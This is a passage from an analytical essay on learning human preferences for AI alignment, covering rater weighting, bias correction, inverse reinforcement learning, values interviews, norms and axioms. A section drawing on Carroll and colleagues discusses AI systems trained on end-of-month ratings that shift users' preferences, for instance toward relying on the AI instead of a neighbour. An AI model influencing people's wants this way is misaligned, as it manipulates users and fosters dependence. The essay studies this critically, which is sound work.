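The formula is less useful when the question is which guide people like better, because a resident who disagrees with the majority may be reporting her own taste perfectly. The developer can estimate $e$ from how often each person contradicts herself, but this gives more influence to people with firm views, whose opinions aren't necessarily better. The study of harm ratings showed that dropping inconsistent raters can also remove lenient ones.

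Weighting also gives up a democratic principle called anonymity, under which the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions that there may be reasons to give it up in AI development, since some evaluators have more experience and others add little information because they copy. The paper leaves open whether the norms of voting should apply here at all.

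Pooled answers can look incoherent even when each person's answers are coherent. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 voters who each have a consistent ranking of three options. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), a majority prefers B to C (13 to 10), and a majority prefers C to A (15 to 8). A developer who saw only these totals could mistake this cycle for careless rating. To resolve it, she has to choose a rule for combining the rankings, and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. One of them, the Borda count, awards points by rank and is implicit in some standard forms of RLHF.

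A dishonest rater can be consistent too. Suppose she thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other people to give it 6. If she reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to what she wants. She could do this every time and pass any repeat test. Using the median defeats this tactic, because the median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0.

The main weakness of weighting is that it cannot remove a bias that nearly everyone shares. If most people prefer longer replies, the most consistent raters may be the ones who prefer them most consistently. Developers should deal with shared biases earlier, by showing people replies of equal length in random order. This is easier than repairing the data later, but it only helps with biases the developers have thought of.

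### Subtracting the bias

In the earlier example of a short, accurate reply and a long, vague one, a bias of 0.9 towards length turned the short reply's lead of 0.40 into a deficit of 0.50. A developer who knew the size of the bias could add 0.9 back and recover the original lead. She would not have to exclude any raters, and the method would work even if they all had the same bias.

Researchers study the general problem under the name of inverse reinforcement learning, in which they observe what a person does and infer a reward function, meaning a score for each action in each situation. They need some rule that connects scores with actions. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the commonest rule makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to

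$$e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the choice's expected value to the person and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. It allows for random slips but not for a pull in one direction, so some researchers add particular biases to it. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred how short-sightedly people plan at the same time as what they want.

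Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn the shortcuts people use when choosing between kidney patients. In their model, a person first simplifies each feature, perhaps by noting only whether a patient has any dependents, and then combines the simplified features into a choice. The model also assumes a few weak axioms, such as that the order of the two patients does not matter. The resulting models predicted choices at least as well as earlier ones and were easier to interpret. But such a model cannot show whether someone who treats one dependent the same as five is saving effort, which a developer would want to correct, or believes that the number is morally irrelevant, which a developer would want to respect.

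Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including all her biases. If her behaviour is $\pi$, then

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

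Suppose a resident always takes the short guide. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value to her of the short guide | Value to her of the long guide | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values most |
| **Perverse** | −1 | 0 | Takes what she values least |
| **Indifferent** | 0 | 0 | Takes the short guide whatever she values |

The competent and perverse explanations attribute opposite wishes to her, but all three explanations predict the same choice every time, so watching her for longer cannot show which one is correct. An AI system that accepted the perverse explanation would try to help her by giving her the long guide.

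Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing the scores and replacing "most" with "least" turns the competent explanation into the perverse one and adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic account, in which the resident wants several things and has human biases, needs a much longer program than any row of the table. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the wrong explanations. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is shortest.

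Observers therefore have to bring in what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which they cannot derive from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Two modest assumptions would help a lot with the guides. The first is that the resident chooses competently when she has both guides in front of her and time to read them, which would rule out the perverse explanation. The second is that empty sentences are worth nothing to her, so that any preference for a padded guide over the original would measure how much length alone sways her. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that researchers can identify a reward function exactly if they know some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero, which is a formal assumption similar to the second. That fixes the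 zero point of the scale, but researchers still have to assume how people turn rewards into choices.

Experiments can do some of the work. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyse a user who tries several options repeatedly and learns which works best. Suppose 40% of applications made with one guide succeed, but she remembers half of the failures as successes. Her impression of the success rate is

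$$0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$$

She will behave exactly like an unbiased user of a guide that works 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess which of the two she is.

They also prove that an observer can expose one kind of bias by intervening. If the observer makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts failures more the surer she is, keeps choosing it. The method does not work for biases of a fixed size. For instance, a run of failures would not reveal that a user sometimes overlooks successes but always notices failures.

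A city could test its residents on imaginary grant applications, but it should not sabotage real ones to learn about them. Watching may be enough, because the proof about watching assumes that the observer cannot see whether the option worked, and a city knows which applications succeeded. The bias here also concerns a fact, how well a guide works, so correcting it is much less controversial than correcting what someone wants from a guide.

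People may also still be learning. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), several earlier attempts to model human error assumed that a person's behaviour does not change over time. Under that assumption, a resident's first choice of guide may look like a mistake when it was an experiment.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

Conitzer and colleagues raise a political objection to such corrections. They ask whether people's "true" values correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove valuable information, and whether developers could abuse it "to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback".

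Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes the last worry more serious. It shows that any behaviour can be matched to any set of wishes by choosing a suitable planner, the model of how people act on their wishes. A company can therefore always find a bias to explain away ratings it dislikes. If users mark down responses that promote its products, it can call them irrationally suspicious of advertising and add the points back. Testing the explanation against users' choices doesn't solve the problem, because a self-serving explanation can predict those choices as well as an honest one.

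A company could reduce the risk by choosing its correction before seeing how it changes the result, and by publishing results with and without it. Independent evidence helps most, as it does when analysts discard a choice under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Outsiders can repeat an experiment with padded replies, but they can't check a company's claim that its critics are too suspicious. These safeguards make abuse easier to detect, but the company still decides which biases to look for. If users are biased toward both brevity and flattery, it may study only the one that costs it money.

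*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more basic. Economists have proposed setting aside choices people make under addiction, or counting only those they would make with full information. But preferences do not show what counts as full information, so the economist has to bring in a view of good choice from outside those preferences. One way to avoid imposing such a view is to let people correct their own answers.

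### Asking for values and reasons

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents a procedure for this. It defines a value as a standard people use in making choices that is not merely a means to something else. For example, when someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, checking that it is open is a practical matter, but wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects something she values.

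In their trial, each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The procedure then had three stages:

- An interviewer, itself a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, asked what the AI system should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan, it asked about choices she had made and what she had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which she could edit.
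- The participant read three stories by GPT-4 in which somebody moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether the person had become wiser.
- Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. They ranked the values in the resulting "moral graph" with PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results. A value ranks high under this method if people consider it wiser than other values that also did well.

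The cards are much more specific than the usual names of values. "Honesty" became several cards, including one about admitting the limits of one's evidence and another about noticing how one's words could mislead.

Klingefjord and colleagues ran the procedure with 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics. It typically took 15 minutes. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position.

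High approval is encouraging for a public process, but it doesn't show that the cards pass either test. A person may recognise herself in a well-written card and still act on something else. Researchers would need a second interview to show that she would produce the same card again, and a record of her later choices to show that the card guides them.

Participants also saw cards that other people had written for the three requests and picked those they thought would be wise to apply to their own request. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for the same request and 38.3% of those written for a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that people approve of agreeable cards whatever the situation, which would be a failure of sensitivity. The software had selected cards close to each participant's own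 value, so the two rates were likely to be somewhat similar anyway.

They also hoped the graph would bring out relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. Women who had had or considered an abortion expressed "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the order by simple votes. This is promising, but it concerns a single value, which came up in 22% of 60 conversations.

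Some of the values may have come from the chatbot. GPT-4 conducted the interview, wrote the card and composed stories meant to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's biases could sway participants, and suggest using real people's accounts of how their values changed instead of GPT-4's stories. They can also reply that anyone can inspect the cards and trace an arrow back to the people who voted for it, which is impossible with a reward model, but those people may still have been persuaded by the story. The simplest check would be to have GPT-4 write each story in both directions. If some people thought a character grew wiser by moving from A to B, and others thought the same of a move from B to A, the arrow would reflect how the stories were written.

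*Full-Stack Alignment*, which all three co-wrote, generalises the approach. Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which record why people want something and how their values support one another. A ranking records neither, so someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. They hope that richer models would separate lasting values from addictions and fads, and help AI systems apply values in new situations. They admit that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few working examples. The 2024 paper did not test a model trained on its graph, so there is no evidence yet that the extra detail leads to better behaviour.

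### Following norms or axioms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems rely less on preferences. They argue that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. The standards for a grant guide might include stating the rules correctly and not encouraging false claims. Some applicants might well prefer a guide that taught them to exaggerate the damage. That preference would be a bad reason to write such a guide, even if it was coherent and accurately predicted what the applicants did.

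Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that developers often confuse judgements of harm with overall preferences. A rater who is asked which of two responses is less harmful is applying a standard, and she may personally prefer the more harmful one. If the complaint is right, developers should check whether she applied the standard correctly, not whether she would choose that response for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for learning reward functions in narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another.

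However, finding out which norms people accept also means eliciting values, and people can endorse a norm in one wording and reject it in another. Norms that attract wide agreement may also be too vague to use. Klingefjord and colleagues point to an earlier exercise in which the public helped write principles for an AI system. It produced the instruction to "choose the response that has the most good qualities". A supporter of norms can reply that people usually know more about what a tutor or a clerk ought to do than about what an abstract good is worth to them. Professions have also long argued about such duties in public. This reply is fair for established roles but weaker for an AI companion, whose role has little history.

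*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) proposes aligning AI systems with axioms that people state in advance rather than with the behaviour researchers observe. It argues that people are fairly good at defining rational principles but rather bad at following them. Most people accept transitivity, for example, but when there are many options they often choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. An AI system that copied their choices would reproduce these inconsistencies.

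Some researchers elicit preferences in a way that rules out circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Once a person has said that she prefers A to B and B to C, they record that she prefers A to C without asking. This saves time and respects a principle she accepts, but it also removes a sign that her answers may be unreliable. Someone who tossed a coin for all three comparisons would produce a circle a quarter of the time. If the researchers filled in the third answer, she would always produce a consistent ranking, and nobody could tell from it that her answers were random.

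The experimental evidence comes from comparing two ways of choosing the next word in GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. One produced text more similar to human writing, by a standard measure (87% against 83%). The other scored higher on a measure that rewards coherent and varied text (90% against 82%). Human judges preferred the second method's text, with 66% choosing it for coherence and 59% for fluency. So imitating people's writing was not the best way to please readers. But the experiment used people's observed preferences to decide the winner, which makes it an awkward argument against relying on those preferences.

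Rodemann and colleagues concede that training on human feedback can make a model perform better at a given size. Axioms settle very little by themselves. Transitivity, for example, rules out some combinations of preferences but doesn't help anyone choose between an honest reply and a kind one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that people can be rational without a single consistent ranking of everything. On that view, someone who gives no firm answer about honesty and kindness has made no error, and supplying one for her would misrepresent her.

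### When the system changes what people want

All of these approaches become harder to apply when the system that learns people's preferences also changes them. For example, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a study of people who talked to an AI system every day for a month. At the start and end, they said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with an AI system or a human.

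| Assigned conversations | Preferred AI at the start | Preferred AI at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| **Any topic** | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| **Non-personal** | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups started at different levels, but the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for initial preferences, with the odds of preferring AI at the end about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. A developer who asked only at the end might take the 43.2% as a sign of what people want from AI, even though the system had helped to produce that figure. The change may not be bad, since some participants may have discovered that the system was a good listener, but the figures would look the same if they had merely got out of the habit of talking to friends.

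Preferences also change without AI. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a study that measured people's preferences before and after life events and found a clear shift after about 17.5% of the events. Research on an AI system's influence therefore needs a comparison group, such as the people who had non-personal conversations.

Micah Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In standard reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their version, the action can also change the reward function. For example, a resident might usually talk to her neighbour about her troubles, but a month of talking to an AI system instead could change how she scores the two options.

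| | Score by her original preferences | Score by her preferences after a month with the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks to her neighbour** | 6 | 4 |
| **Talks to the AI system** | 3 | 7 |

Developers who train a system for high end-of-month ratings reward it for moving her from the first column to the second. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods can encourage questionable influence in this way. One cautious rule they consider lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences involved. The system fails this test because 3 is less than 6, so it should leave her to her neighbour.

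Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing, since doing nothing always satisfies it. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable, partly because asking about a preference already affects it, so they propose limiting that influence instead. Under their proposal, a system should not create more than a set amount of conflict between a person's short-term wants and her long-term commitments, and she should be able to look back on the whole process and endorse it.

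The second limit is weak by itself, because the resident would endorse the month that changed her preferences if she judged it by her later ones. Kanwal and Tran therefore want further limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and somebody still has to decide how much conflict or regret is too much.

Changing preferences are a problem for each of the earlier approaches. A developer who weights people by consistency would count a resident who changed her mind as unreliable. A developer who corrects for bias would have to decide whether the change was learning or error. An interview by a chatbot could shift the values it records. Norms have an advantage because a rule that an assistant must not encourage dependence applies whichever of her preferences is right.

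### Experiments that could settle the disagreements

Some of these disputes are about facts, and developers could test them with people who actually need the AI system's help.

| Point of disagreement | Experiment | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Are unstable answers mostly errors? | Have people judge each pair of responses twice. Train one reward model on all answers, one on answers weighted by stability, and one after removing answers at random | Weighting gains support if it best predicts which responses new people use, including people with unusual tastes |
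| Is there one preference beneath a biased answer? | Pad some responses at random, estimate the pull towards length, and predict what people choose after using both versions | Correction gains support if the same adjustment works in several tasks |
| Does an interview find values or supply them? | Randomly assign people to different interviewers and to stories that run in opposite directions, then ask again in private a week later | Interviews gain support if both groups arrive at similar values |
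| Do people want their answers to obey axioms? | Show people their own circular choices and let them revise the choices or leave them | Axioms gain support if most people revise, and keep to the revision later |
| Should norms override ratings? | Build one guide from agreed norms and another from ratings, and assign them at random | Norms gain support if their guide leads to more valid applications and fewer complaints, even if users like it less |
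| Is a change in preference learning or dependence? | Randomly assign use of the system, then have people stop for a month and show them how their answers changed | Learning is more likely if the new preference lasts and people still endorse it |

The experiment on norms is the hardest to interpret because the two sides disagree about what a good result is. If applicants liked the guide built from ratings but filed more invalid claims when using it, a defender of preferences could say the guide had served its users, while a defender of norms could say it had failed at its job. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a good result before anyone saw the data.

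Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to the experiment on padded responses. What people choose after using both versions is still behaviour, and a perverse planner could also explain it. The experiment can show which correction works best only if everyone accepts that people who have tried both versions usually know which one they want.
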